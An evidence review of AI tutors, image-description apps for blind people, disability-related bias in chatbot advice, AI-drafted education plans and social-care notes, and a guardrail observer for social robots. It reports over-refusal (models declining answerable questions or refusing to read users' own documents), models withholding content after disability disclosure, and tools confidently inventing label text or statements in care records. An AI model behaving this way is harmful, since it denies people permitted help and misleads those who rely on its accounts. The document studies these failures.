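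Students learned at least as much with LearnLM's drafts as with human tutors alone. They solved 66.2% of new problems on the following topic, compared with 60.7% after purely human tutoring. The 5.5-point difference is encouraging but uncertain in a trial of this size. LearnLM was also supervised, as Therabot was in its trial, so the result doesn't show how well it would teach alone. Students may also have answered more carefully because they believed their tutor was human, and a school that openly used AI would lose that effect.

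Tutor CoPilot, from researchers at Stanford University, leaves more of the work to a human tutor. The tutor runs the conversation and can ask for suggestions on what to write next, then use, edit or ignore them. In a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 students, tutors' access to these suggestions made their students four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. Tutors with the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, which suggests that it improved their teaching.

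Both systems still need a paid tutor for each conversation, so neither is as cheap as Khanmigo, which cost about $15 per student per year. LearnLM might save more labour if one tutor could approve drafts for several students at once, but the tutor would then give each draft less attention. A tutor can often tell from the student's next answer whether a message worked, while a teacher who reviews an AI-drafted special-education plan may wait months for comparable feedback.

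### How far the results generalise

The research is growing quickly but still covers few ordinary classrooms. A review that Stanford's AI Hub for Education published on November 10, 2026 counts 52 studies that can support conclusions about cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, whereas the March review had none. The new review warns against assuming that the findings apply broadly to American schools. It includes research published up to June 2026, so it omits the Khanmigo trial, the Maryland study and the work on error correction.

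The March review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), concluded that AI improves students' work while they have access to it, but that results are mixed once they lose access. It also found tutors with guardrails more promising than general chatbots. Later evidence supports the first conclusion well. Support for guardrails is narrower, since the Turkish trial found that they prevented harm, but not that they improved learning beyond ordinary practice.

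The size of the benefit varies widely. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), access to the AI tutor Medly raised British students' science scores by about a third of a standard deviation compared with their usual revision. However, many students dropped out, the follow-up was short and the test closely matched the curriculum. Oreopoulos and Low cite a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations from a WhatsApp maths tutor that students in Ghana used in two school sessions a week. Khanmigo's programme produced less than a quarter of that gain over a full year, on a general maths test.

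Effects tend to be larger when studies are short, tests are close to the practised material and conversations are scheduled. A school that only gives students access to a tutor will therefore probably see a result closer to Khanmigo's.

The most useful study would randomly assign students to do the same exercises with or without the AI tutor, then test them all without it. Oreopoulos and Low have tried this with one class in Hamilton County, where they also varied whether students had to use the tutor after a mistake. Help from the AI made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the estimated benefit was small, and one class was too small a sample to show whether it was real.

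## AI descriptions of images for blind people

A blind person usually can't check an AI description against the photograph, whereas a student who doubts an AI tutor's hint can work through the problem again. Many blind people still use AI descriptions every day, because they often have no quicker way to find out what is in a tin or an envelope.

### How the apps work

Microsoft's Seeing AI and the Danish app Be My Eyes let blind people take a photo with a phone, hear a short description and ask follow-up questions, such as how much sugar a serving contains. Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers over live video, and in 2023 it added Be My AI, which runs on an OpenAI model. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) reports that the company had passed one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers by March 2026, and that users can still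 call a volunteer.

Blind people have long used screen readers, which read a document's text aloud. If a word sounds garbled, the user can go through it letter by letter. An image-reading model instead generates a likely description of what is in a photo. When part of a label is unclear, the model may fill the gap with plausible words, and the user has no original text to check them against.

Users are usually advised to check what the model writes, and blind people try to. The 26 people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) tested apps in familiar places, used their other senses, switched between apps and asked sighted people. But people can't tell two tins of the same size apart by touch. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users, including one whose app described tinned pears as peaches. The respondent's husband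 is very allergic to peaches, so the opposite mistake could have been dangerous. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Some users also don't expect such errors. A participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) trusted package text because they assumed "the app would not invent information".

### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

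The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, including 368 who were blind or had low vision. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, then analysed the answers of 622 people who used AI image descriptions. This group included 290 blind or low-vision people, about half of whom used the descriptions every day. Reading text was their most common use (93%), followed by describing photos and scenes (78% each).

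Among these blind and low-vision users, 21% said that a mistake in a description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One participant photographed a tube of skin medicine and asked how to use it, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That error was absurd enough to notice, but a wrong dose for real tablets might not have been. Another participant used AI to read tax forms and would have made serious filing mistakes if a person hadn't checked.

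The 21% figure is the share of users who remembered harm, so it doesn't show how often descriptions are wrong. It also doesn't show that each error is more dangerous for blind users, because only 9% of sighted users relied on descriptions daily. The figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Some users may not count the errors they notice, since *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that blind people sometimes blame themselves when the AI fails. The sample was unusually well educated, with more than 70% holding a university degree. Only 30 participants were over 75, although sight loss is most common in old age.

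Disabled users rated image descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but rated automatic speech captions as less accurate. *Harms of AI in Various Contexts*, a chapter of the American Foundation for the Blind's report, suggests that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. This is plausible, though the two groups may also have used the tools for different tasks.

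The apps also have considerable benefits. In the survey, 60% of users said they would rather have AI than a person read sensitive documents to them if the app neither saved nor shared the images, but only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI if the app shared the images with a technology company. In another study, a Paralympic athlete used an app to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill, and a sculptor asked how his work would look to a sighted person. They could have asked someone, but the app let them find out whenever they wanted.

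### Error rates by task

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 experienced users for two weeks in late 2024. They used an app that ran on GPT-4o and resembled Seeing AI. The app's first description of a photo contained no false details 92% of the time. But when participants asked follow-up questions answerable from the photo, the app gave false information 22% of the time and declined to answer another 11% of the time.

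| Task | Questions | Correct | Contained false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 156 | 41% (including partly correct) | 35% |
| Identifying objects | 121 | 58% | – |
| Confirming something | 104 | 68% | – |
| Describing features such as colour | 86 | 77% | – |
| Locating objects | 21 | – | about 32% |

Reading text was the most common task and the least reliable. The mistakes were often small and hard to notice, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg or a wrong cooking time. Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so they probably make fewer mistakes, but a blind user would find small errors in numbers just as hard to detect.

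Participants rarely asked about people, and the app usually declined when they did. It refused to tell one participant someone's gender or eye colour, but it told two others what they themselves looked like. The main problem was inconsistency, though participants asked too few of these questions to estimate an error rate.

Navigation is harder because the model has to judge positions and distances. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested open models on videos recorded by visually impaired people. Even the best answered only 63–64% of spatial questions correctly. In an example from *PAVE* (2026), nearly all the standard models described the path to an escalator as clear although a pedestrian was standing directly ahead. A blind participant in *SceneScout* (2025) found that a street description wrongly included audible pedestrian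 signals at a crossing. These are single cases, but either error could lead to an injury.

### Why poor photographs cause errors

A blind person taking a photo can't visually check whether a product's label is sharp and fully in the frame. Garg and colleagues measured how much this affects AI descriptions, using 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, because a user often needs to know which soup is in the tin. The table shows the percentage of products that each model identified correctly.

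| Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Rotated only | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Badly framed only | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Blurred only | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Several flaws | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
| All flawed photos | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1's error rate was nearly 17 times as high on flawed photos as on good ones. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers kept only photos in which they could identify the product themselves. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier check of 265 photos of medicine packaging in which only 46% were legible, and neither a person nor a better model could reliably read the rest.

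Blur makes small print unreadable before large lettering, so a model may recognise the brand but miss the flavour or dose. Bad framing cuts words off, and the model has to guess the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly completed "Tid" as Tide, the detergent. Molmo read "organics" on a carton of almond milk and wrongly named a brand whose cartons look completely different. Both answers were guesses, and a user who hears only the result can't tell which one to trust. Garg and colleagues suspect that the models were trained mostly on sharp photos.

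Blurred photos remain a problem even for better models. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (October 2026) reported that blur lowered accuracy in every model tested, and that three leading models lost about as much accuracy as people did. Models may therefore be approaching the limit of the information in a blurred photo. But the test involved naming objects, and reading small print on a label is probably harder.

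### Stating uncertainty

One possible guardrail is to have the model state how sure it is. The best evidence that this changes decisions comes from a board-game experiment with sighted people in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). Some participants could not see the board and relied on an AI's descriptions and advice. When the AI hedged its descriptions, they accepted wrong moves 21 percentage points less often and did about as well as people who could see the board. The reduction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and mistakes in a game matter much less than mistakes in identifying medicine.

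Hedging helps only if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Garg and colleagues note that current models sometimes sound sure when they are wrong and hesitant when they are right. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) quotes Anders Søgaard, who helped test the open models, as saying that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences encourages overconfidence, because raters dislike answers such as "I am unsure".

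A general warning that AI can make mistakes does little to help blind users because it appears with both right and wrong answers. A specific warning, such as "The dose is 100 or 200 mg, but the first digit is blurred," lets the user know which detail to check.

### Declining to answer and asking for another photo

A model could also decline to answer when a photo doesn't contain the answer, but a model that declines every question would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the open model LLaVA correctly declined 97% of unanswerable questions, but it also called almost all the answerable ones unanswerable. Instructions to be careful can have the wrong effect. In one example from *TRAPSBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to name the colour on top of a die when the video showed it, then confidently answered "Blue" when the video did not.

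Many tests also make declining to answer look easier than it is. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that these tests tell the model to look for unanswerable questions, whereas a blind user asks only what the label says.

GPT-4o's refusals in the diary study were mostly about privacy. It refused to read details from one participant's letter but read out another's letter about salary payments. When text was illegible, it tended to guess rather than refuse. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions without the user's consent. A sighted person can read their own bank statement without anyone's permission, but an app that refuses to read one may force a blind person to show it to a stranger.

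Asking for another photo is often better than declining outright, because a good photo can remove the cause of the error. Based on Garg and colleagues' figures, replacing every flawed photo with a good one would cut GPT-4.1's error rate from 25% to about 1.5%. Real users would gain less, since their second photo may be no better than the first. About 63% of the survey's respondents already needed two or three photos per product, and two-thirds of those who answered said taking a good photo was the hardest part.

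An app that asks for a better photo has to include directions for taking one. One respondent complained that it isn't enough to report a bad photo, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Seeing AI beeps to help users find a barcode, but 27 of the 41 people who commented on this feature had mixed or negative experiences. Users asked for instructions such as "move the camera left", and for the app to turn on the phone's light automatically. Clear directions won't help everyone, because some people can't hold a phone steady.

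Users can also get unnecessary requests for more photos. In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly reported that no chairs were free and suggested taking more photos, while two other models gave directions. Repeated requests could make the app useless to someone standing in a busy room.

### Comparing models or calling a sighted person

Blind people already compare image descriptions from different apps by hand. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presented a system that automates this comparison. The system collected three descriptions each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The 15 blind and low-vision participants flagged 2.62 unreliable claims per image with this summary, compared with 0.53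 with a single description.

Most of the extra flags were justified. Across the study, correct flags on false or speculative claims rose from 18 to 91, while false alarms rose only from 5 to 13. But the researchers had chosen difficult images, given participants up to four minutes for each, and asked them to look for errors, which people rarely do in everyday use. Agreement between models also does not prove that a description is correct, because all four models that Garg and colleagues tested failed to identify the same blurred, rotated box of cough medicine.

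A sighted person can provide a more independent check. Over live video, a volunteer can also ask the user to turn the bottle, which solves the photo problem. Handing off to a person is much simpler here than in mental health, since almost any sighted person can read a label. Among Garg and colleagues' respondents, 53% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most, while 56% leaned towards AI alone when personal privacy mattered most. More than 45% would rely mostly on AI for medication labels, despite warnings from several apps, so offering human help doesn't ensure that people will use it.

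### Refusals and confident errors

A refusal also has a downside, as it does when a chatbot deflects someone in distress. A sighted user can look at the object instead, but a blind user may be left with no description. If the only alternative is no answer, the model should follow the same rule as for crisis alarms and answer only when its chance of being right exceeds C / (B + C), where B is here the good of a right answer and C the harm of a wrong one.

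Misidentifying a soft drink might do about as much harm as identifying it correctly does good, so an AI should name the drink if it is at least 50% likely to be right. If misidentifying a medicine did 50 times as much harm as identifying it correctly did good, the threshold would be 50/51, or about 98%. GPT-4.1 identified 75% of products in flawed photos and 98.5% in good ones. On those figures, it should name the drink from either photo but the medicine only from a good one. Some blind users already reason this way. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi.

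The threshold also depends on what else the user can do. If a volunteer can answer within a minute, the user loses little when the app declines, so the app can be strict. If the document is private or nobody is available, a doubtful answer may be better than none, as long as the user knows it is doubtful.

The app could also give a partial answer. Garg and colleagues recommend research on partial abstention, in which a model gives the details it is confident about and withholds the rest. For the tube of skin medicine, the app could read out the name, say that the directions are out of focus, tell the user which way to turn the tube, and offer to call a volunteer if the next photo is no clearer.

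## Advice, education plans and care records for people with disabilities

A model can misrepresent a disabled person by filling gaps in its information about them with stereotypes or invented details, as well as make factual errors about objects, such as misreading a label for a blind person. If the model misrepresents someone in advice to them, they can at least read it and object. Errors in education plans and care records are harder to stop because other people write these documents and act on them, sometimes years later.

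### Advice that changes when a user mentions autism

In a paired-prompt test, researchers send a model two requests that differ in only one detail, such as whether the user mentions being autistic. A model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers repeat both versions many times and compare how often each piece of advice appears.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, ran the largest test of this kind for autism, with 345,000 replies from six models. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes. For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The models wrote 120 variations on each dilemma and then had to choose one of the two options. To check that the dilemmas captured the stereotypes, the researchers first compared users who claimed the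 trait with users who claimed its opposite. They then compared users who disclosed autism with users who disclosed nothing.

The table shows the four kinds of decision that disclosure affected most consistently. The gap is the difference between the two rates at which a piece of advice was given, divided by the larger rate.

| Decision | Advice that became more common | Models with a significant change | Largest gap |
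|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a social invitation | Decline | 6 of 6 | 0.79 |
| Whether to try something new | Stick with a favourite | 6 of 6 | 0.73 |
| Whether to go on a date | Stay at home | 5 of 6 | 0.40 |
| Whether to confront someone | Let it go | 5 of 6 | 0.20 |

The largest gap came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which recommended declining the invitation in 74.4% of replies to autistic users and 15.5% of the others:

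(74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 ≈ 0.79

A gap is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 5% to 10% would also give a gap of 0.5. Here the rates are far apart. Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, compared with about four expected by chance. It made almost no difference to the advice on dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness or honesty.

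Stereotypes explain only part of this. If a model treated autistic users as introverts, mentioning autism should change its advice most in the same dilemmas where saying "I am introverted" does. That happened for some stereotypes, but each model's average correlation between the two effects was only 0.01 to 0.33. A general tendency to recommend the safer option to autistic people fits the results better.

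Wohn and colleagues also showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, but another thought the advice made sense. A third preferred caution to being "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Several liked the more concrete, step-by-step style that autistic users seemed to get, but others found it condescending to assume they needed extra help. Only one said they would not mention autism when asking for advice.

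The percentages probably don't describe current products, because all six models are now old and a chatbot that can answer freely would often discuss both options instead of choosing one. The test also can't establish which advice was better, because nobody knows how often a tired autistic person should decline an invitation. The right rate may well differ from the rate for everyone else.

### When the answer should stay the same

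Most people who mention autism to a chatbot want the answer to take it into account, so giving the same advice as it would without that detail would often be a failure. A better standard is whether the change in advice serves a need the user has expressed. This standard is easiest to apply when the disability has no bearing on the substance of the question.

*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases by asking five open models 500 questions from fields such as physics, law and medicine, with and without each of 26 disclosures, which produced 65,000 pairs of answers. In one example, a model asked to derive the Black–Scholes equation, used to price financial options, gave the full derivation. When the user had first asked about screen reader settings, the model left out all the equations, compared options to insurance and offered to "keep things at this conceptual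 level". Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so this user needed the same mathematics in a different format.

Upadhyay and colleagues report an average content loss of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the largest losses in physics and mathematics. Much of that score may be noise. For notation, for instance, the loss is:

max(0, 1 − density with disclosure / density without disclosure)

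The scale counts an answer with less notation as a loss but counts one with more notation as zero. If answers differ only by chance, the average is therefore above zero even when disclosure has no effect. The researchers generated only one answer per condition, so they can't tell how much two ordinary answers to the same question would differ on this scale.

Two other results are more convincing because the opposite outcome was possible. Human raters preferred the answer without disclosure in 82.4% of comparisons, and answers after disclosure were written at a reading level about 0.9 school grades lower. Some of the difference may come from the earlier conversation about assistive technology, which the control answers lacked. Short disclosures such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility", which avoid that problem, had a smaller effect. The researchers also found the behaviour in newer commercial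 models, but only on questions they picked because the open models did badly on them.

Users can reduce how much a model has to infer about them by stating a need instead of a diagnosis. The 12 disabled adults in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) mostly did this already. A request for wheelchair-accessible date ideas, for example, gives the model the relevant fact. But people who have to add "give me the full derivation" to every question are doing extra work because of their disability. Upadhyay and colleagues call this extra work an "inclusion tax".

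Chatbots that remember earlier conversations save users from repeating themselves, but they can also bring up a disability where it is irrelevant. When Taheri, who is disabled, used an assistant, it inserted a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of the memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without a request from the user, and for 35% of the users they included health information. Disabled people may therefore not know that a chatbot keeps such records about them.

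### AI-drafted education plans

An individualized education program is a teaching plan and, as Government Technology points out, a legal document. Pupils who need adjustments for a disability but not special education can instead have a 504 plan, which lists accommodations such as extra time in tests.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* found that 57% of special education teachers used AI for these plans in 2024–25, up from 39% a year earlier. Some 31% used it to find trends in a pupil's progress, 30% to summarise plans, 28% to choose accommodations and 21% to write the narrative section. The share who had used it to write a whole plan rose from 8% to 15%. The increase in overall use is too large to be chance in a survey of this size, but the earlier survey asked about ChatGPT and other generative AI, while the later one asked about AI in general.

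A teacher who asks a model to reword a goal has already supplied the facts about the child. If the model chooses the accommodations or writes the whole plan, it has to supply some of those facts itself, without direct knowledge of the child.

Studies of quality have mostly looked at the wording of goals, where AI does well. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) summarises a trial in which Rakap randomly assigned 22 novice teachers to write goals for autistic children with or without ChatGPT. The teachers who used ChatGPT took less time and wrote goals that raters scored higher. Edutopia describes a study led by a University of Virginia researcher that found no significant difference in quality between goals written by experienced teachers and those written by ChatGPT. Together these results suggest that AI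 helps novice teachers write goals closer in quality to those of experienced teachers.

A rater can tell from the text whether a goal is specific and measurable, but judging whether it is the right goal requires knowing the child. "Will read 60 words a minute by June" is well written even if the child's real difficulty is understanding the words. Plans written by people may not fit the child either, since Education Week reports that many were boilerplate before teachers had AI. A fair test would therefore compare plans written with AI to those that overworked teachers actually write, and judge both by the child's progress, which these studies of goals did not measure.

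Georgetown Law (2025) applied the paired-prompt method to a plan generator from MagicSchool, an American company that makes AI tools for teachers. The testers described two autistic pupils identically except for gender, and the generator summarised them in ways that seemed to reflect gender stereotypes. A single pair of outputs could differ by chance, so the result justifies further testing but does not measure bias.

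Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media gave tools from MagicSchool and Google the same description of a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names typical of white pupils and 50 times with names typical of Black pupils. The tools recommended different interventions for the two groups.

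Teachers can also break American privacy law by entering details such as test results into an unsecured tool. Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) raises particular concern about free tools. In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, 60% of students with a plan worried about privacy, compared with 42% of other students. Removing the child's name helps, but a rare diagnosis can still identify a child in a small school. The more details a teacher leaves out, the more the model has to rely on general information about the disability. A tool that the school has approved for confidential data lets the teacher include the details that make a plan individual.

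Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to generate education plans with AI, because a good plan draws on many sources over a long time and the tools have only a little of that information. A Johns Hopkins University specialist quoted in Government Technology argues that AI can handle the procedural "nuts and bolts" and free the team to make sure the plan reflects what the child needs. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second depends on teachers spending the saved time on the child. Just under two-thirds of students with plans, and of parents whose children have them, thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI this way.

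### AI notes in social care

In British social care, AI transcription tools record and transcribe conversations between social workers and clients, then draft the notes or an assessment. CARE (2026), a British Christian charity, reports that 85 local authorities use them. The main study, published in February 2026, comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

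Social workers were enthusiastic about AI tools and reported less administrative work, a better work-life balance and more attention for their clients, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* mentions staff who gained little because they had too little training, and one whose casual way of talking with people did not suit a transcript. Some clients find being recorded difficult, for example because it reminds them of a police interview.

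It is less clear how much time the tools save. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, claimed that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, which introduced the research, said evidence was urgently needed. Interviews can establish that people feel they save time, but not how much. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that councils' own evaluations have concentrated on efficiency. That is a poor measure by itself, because social workers save more time when they don't check the drafts.

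Some of the drafts contain statements that nobody made. CARE reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. Such a warning could later lead a social worker to restrict someone's independence or question their fitness as a parent. A disabled man could lose hours of care because of an invented statement that he can wash without help. The next assessment may repeat the statement, and someone who reads both documents may take the second as confirmation of the first.

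Social workers are responsible for catching these errors. But the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that views of the tools' accuracy and of what a "human in the loop" means "vary significantly". One social worker may compare the draft with the recording, while another may only correct the spelling. Listening again to a one-hour visit takes an hour, which could cancel out all the time the tool saved.

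Even careful checking leaves errors in a long record. Suppose, as an illustration, that a tool invents one statement in 200, each note contains 40 statements, and the social worker catches 80% of the inventions. One in 1,000 statements in the finished notes is then false. If errors are independent, about 4% of the notes contain one. Over 25 visits, the chance that a person's record contains at least one is:

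1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

### Why reviewers miss errors

The false suicide warnings got into official records even though social workers were responsible for checking them. Either someone read the draft and missed the error, or nobody read it properly. Interviews can't show how often staff miss errors, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for research on how much oversight is needed. A council could measure its own miss rate by adding known errors to practice drafts and counting how many its staff find.

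Some errors can't be seen in a single document. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2025) that the differences between behaviour plans were more worrying than obvious stereotypes because teachers could miss them more easily. Suppose a tool recommends a harsh measure for 30% of Black pupils and 15% of white pupils with identical descriptions. Each plan may look reasonable on its own. Even a test with 50 plans per group would detect that difference less than half the time, so a teacher with a dozen pupils has almost no chance of noticing it. The company or school district has to test for this kind of bias with repeated paired prompts before teachers use the tool.

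A fluent explanation can also make a reviewer less critical. When Wohn and colleagues showed participants charts of how autism changed the models' advice, many assumed the reasoning was condescending. Some changed their minds after reading a model's explanation, which might mention the autistic person's comfort. The explanation may have been sensible for that user, but the pattern in the chart remained, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice. A teacher who reads a well-argued plan sees the explanation without a chart that would show such a pattern.

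Omissions are probably the hardest errors to find, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. A blind student who gets the insurance comparison may never learn that other people got the derivation. Training might help reviewers, but only 17% of teachers in the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey said their training had covered how to monitor and check AI systems.

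### Knowledge of the person, links to sources and the right to correct

Review works best when the reviewer knows the person and reads the draft soon after the meeting. A social worker who attended will probably notice a false mention of suicide when reading the draft that afternoon, but may be less sure three weeks later. A manager who did not attend can judge only whether the note sounds plausible. The people who gain most from AI drafts may also be the least able to check them. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which more than half of special educators did not feel prepared to write an education plan alone after their training.

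Linking each statement to its source would make checking faster. If a sentence about suicidal thoughts links to the matching moment in the recording, the social worker can check it in seconds. The social worker can also see which sentences have no link and may be made up. The link should lead to the audio, because the transcript may be wrong. In an education plan, each need could link to a test result, a classroom observation or a parent's comment. This would also make boilerplate easier to spot, because it has no source in the child's own history.

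Links do little about omissions, and they require the council to keep sensitive recordings for longer. A fixed format cannot replace links. *Automated IEP Generation* describes a system that turns interviews with Taiwanese parents into a ladder of goals, using a set structure that guarantees the output has the right fields. But if the interview never covered a topic, a required field makes the model more likely to fabricate an entry.

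The disabled person or a parent can catch errors that both of these methods miss, because they know what they said, what the draft left out and whether a true statement gives the wrong impression. Taheri and colleagues' participants wanted to know where a fact in a chatbot's memory had come from, and to control where it could apply, who could see it and how long it would last. Four of the eight who discussed a switch for each message did not want one, so controls that need constant attention are unlikely to work.

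British data protection law lets people request their records and ask for corrections, but few will request a file they have no reason to doubt, and by the time an error is found, a decision may rest on it. It would be better to go through the draft with the person before it becomes final, in a form they can use, such as large print, plain language or a conversation with an advocate. This takes time, and some people won't want to do it. Attitudes to the tools also differ. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, sorted them into groups ranging from "enthusiasts" to the "resistant".

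A social worker may also disagree with the person about what happened. The record can then contain both accounts, each labelled, since a professional's honest judgement should not be removed because the person dislikes it. But nobody holds the view expressed in an invented statement, so the council should remove it from the note and from every later document that includes it.

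## Social robots whose replies are checked before they speak

Rebecca Ramnauth and Brian Scassellati of Yale University and Dražen Brščić of Kyoto University gave their conversational social robots a runtime observer, called the Grounded Observer, because a robot can't take back what it has said. A language model proposes a reply, and the observer accepts it, requires another or substitutes a fixed fallback before the robot speaks.

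In their 2026 paper on guardrails, Ramnauth and colleagues describe three uses: making small talk, training autistic adults at home, and calming upset children at an American primary school. The paper gives no outcome figures for any of them, so the evidence comes from earlier studies.

### Keeping a conversation within bounds

The method borrows from robotics, where engineers often add a separate safety program rather than rely on the movement-planning software to prevent every accident. The safety program blocks a movement towards a hot stove, for example, even if the planning software selects it.

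To apply this to conversation, Ramnauth and colleagues first define a state, s, which covers everything that affects what happens next, such as the messages so far, the user's apparent mood and who else is in the room. An action, a, is whatever the system does next, usually a reply. Each action moves the conversation to a new state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Here t counts the turns, f describes how the conversation develops, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for everything outside the system's control, above all the user's reaction.

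The safe set, S, contains all acceptable states. For a tutor, it might exclude any state in which a pupil has just received several blunt corrections in a row. An action is admissible if it keeps the conversation in the safe set however the user reacts:

A(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in S for every possible ξ}

A conversation that starts in the safe set stays there as long as the system always has an admissible action available and takes only admissible actions. Roboticists call this property forward invariance.

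The guarantee is sound in theory, but its main condition is almost impossible to meet with people, because a user can respond to even the kindest reply by threatening suicide. If the safe set excludes every state in which the user is in danger, no reply is admissible. Limiting the safe set to the robot's own conduct avoids this, but then the guarantee doesn't cover how the user is doing.

In practice, the observer can only estimate which replies are admissible. If π(a | s) is the probability that the language model proposes reply a in state s, the system's final choice follows:

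πₒ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if the observer accepts a, and 0 if it does not

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer removes the replies it rejects, and the remaining replies keep their relative chances. A simple way to do this is to keep generating drafts until one passes.

### How the observer scores a reply

Each rule, which Ramnauth and colleagues call an overlay, applies to features that software can estimate. A rule can forbid a kind of reply, shift the system from one kind to another, or encourage a reply under certain conditions. The rules are separate from the language model, so a clinic could change one without retraining the model.

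The paper's example is a rule that replies to a frustrated user must show empathy. The observer estimates the user's frustration at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough for the rule to apply. The rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50, so a reply that scores e has a shortfall of:

δ = 0.50 − e

The observer accepts the reply if the shortfall is no larger than a chosen tolerance. Ramnauth and colleagues call this tolerance "rigidity", although a smaller value makes the rule stricter.

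| Empathy score | Shortfall | Tolerance of 0.05 | Tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Accepted, perhaps with advice for the next reply | Rejected |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |

When the observer rejects a draft, it sends the language model the rule that the draft broke and a description of how it broke it. The model then writes a new draft, or the system uses a prewritten fallback. A designer would set the tolerance near zero for harmful content and higher for style.

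No instrument can measure empathy the way a sensor measures a robot's distance from a stove. Suppose the empathy score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under the stricter tolerance, a reply that should score 0.47 would still pass about 34% of the time, and one that should score 0.50 would fail about 42% of the time. Chance would decide many borderline cases, though the observer would still reliably reject a reply that should score 0.21.

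### Small talk

Ramnauth and colleagues tested a guardrail on small talk, which rarely hurts anyone, because developers train language models to be informative and helpful, and that is often wrong for casual conversation. A care home resident who asks how a robot would spend the weekend doesn't want a detailed weather forecast. Good small talk is hard to define, but unwanted advice and long lists of facts are fairly easy to detect.

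In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) first measured the problem without an observer. Three volunteers held 150 text conversations with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, each prompted in one sentence to be a friendly companion who makes small talk. Two raters, who did not know whether a person or a model had written each message, scored the messages from 1 to 5. The models averaged 4.55 for wordiness and 4.54 for specificity, compared with 1.23 and 1.66 for the volunteers. For coherence, the models averaged 1.88 and the volunteers 4.56.

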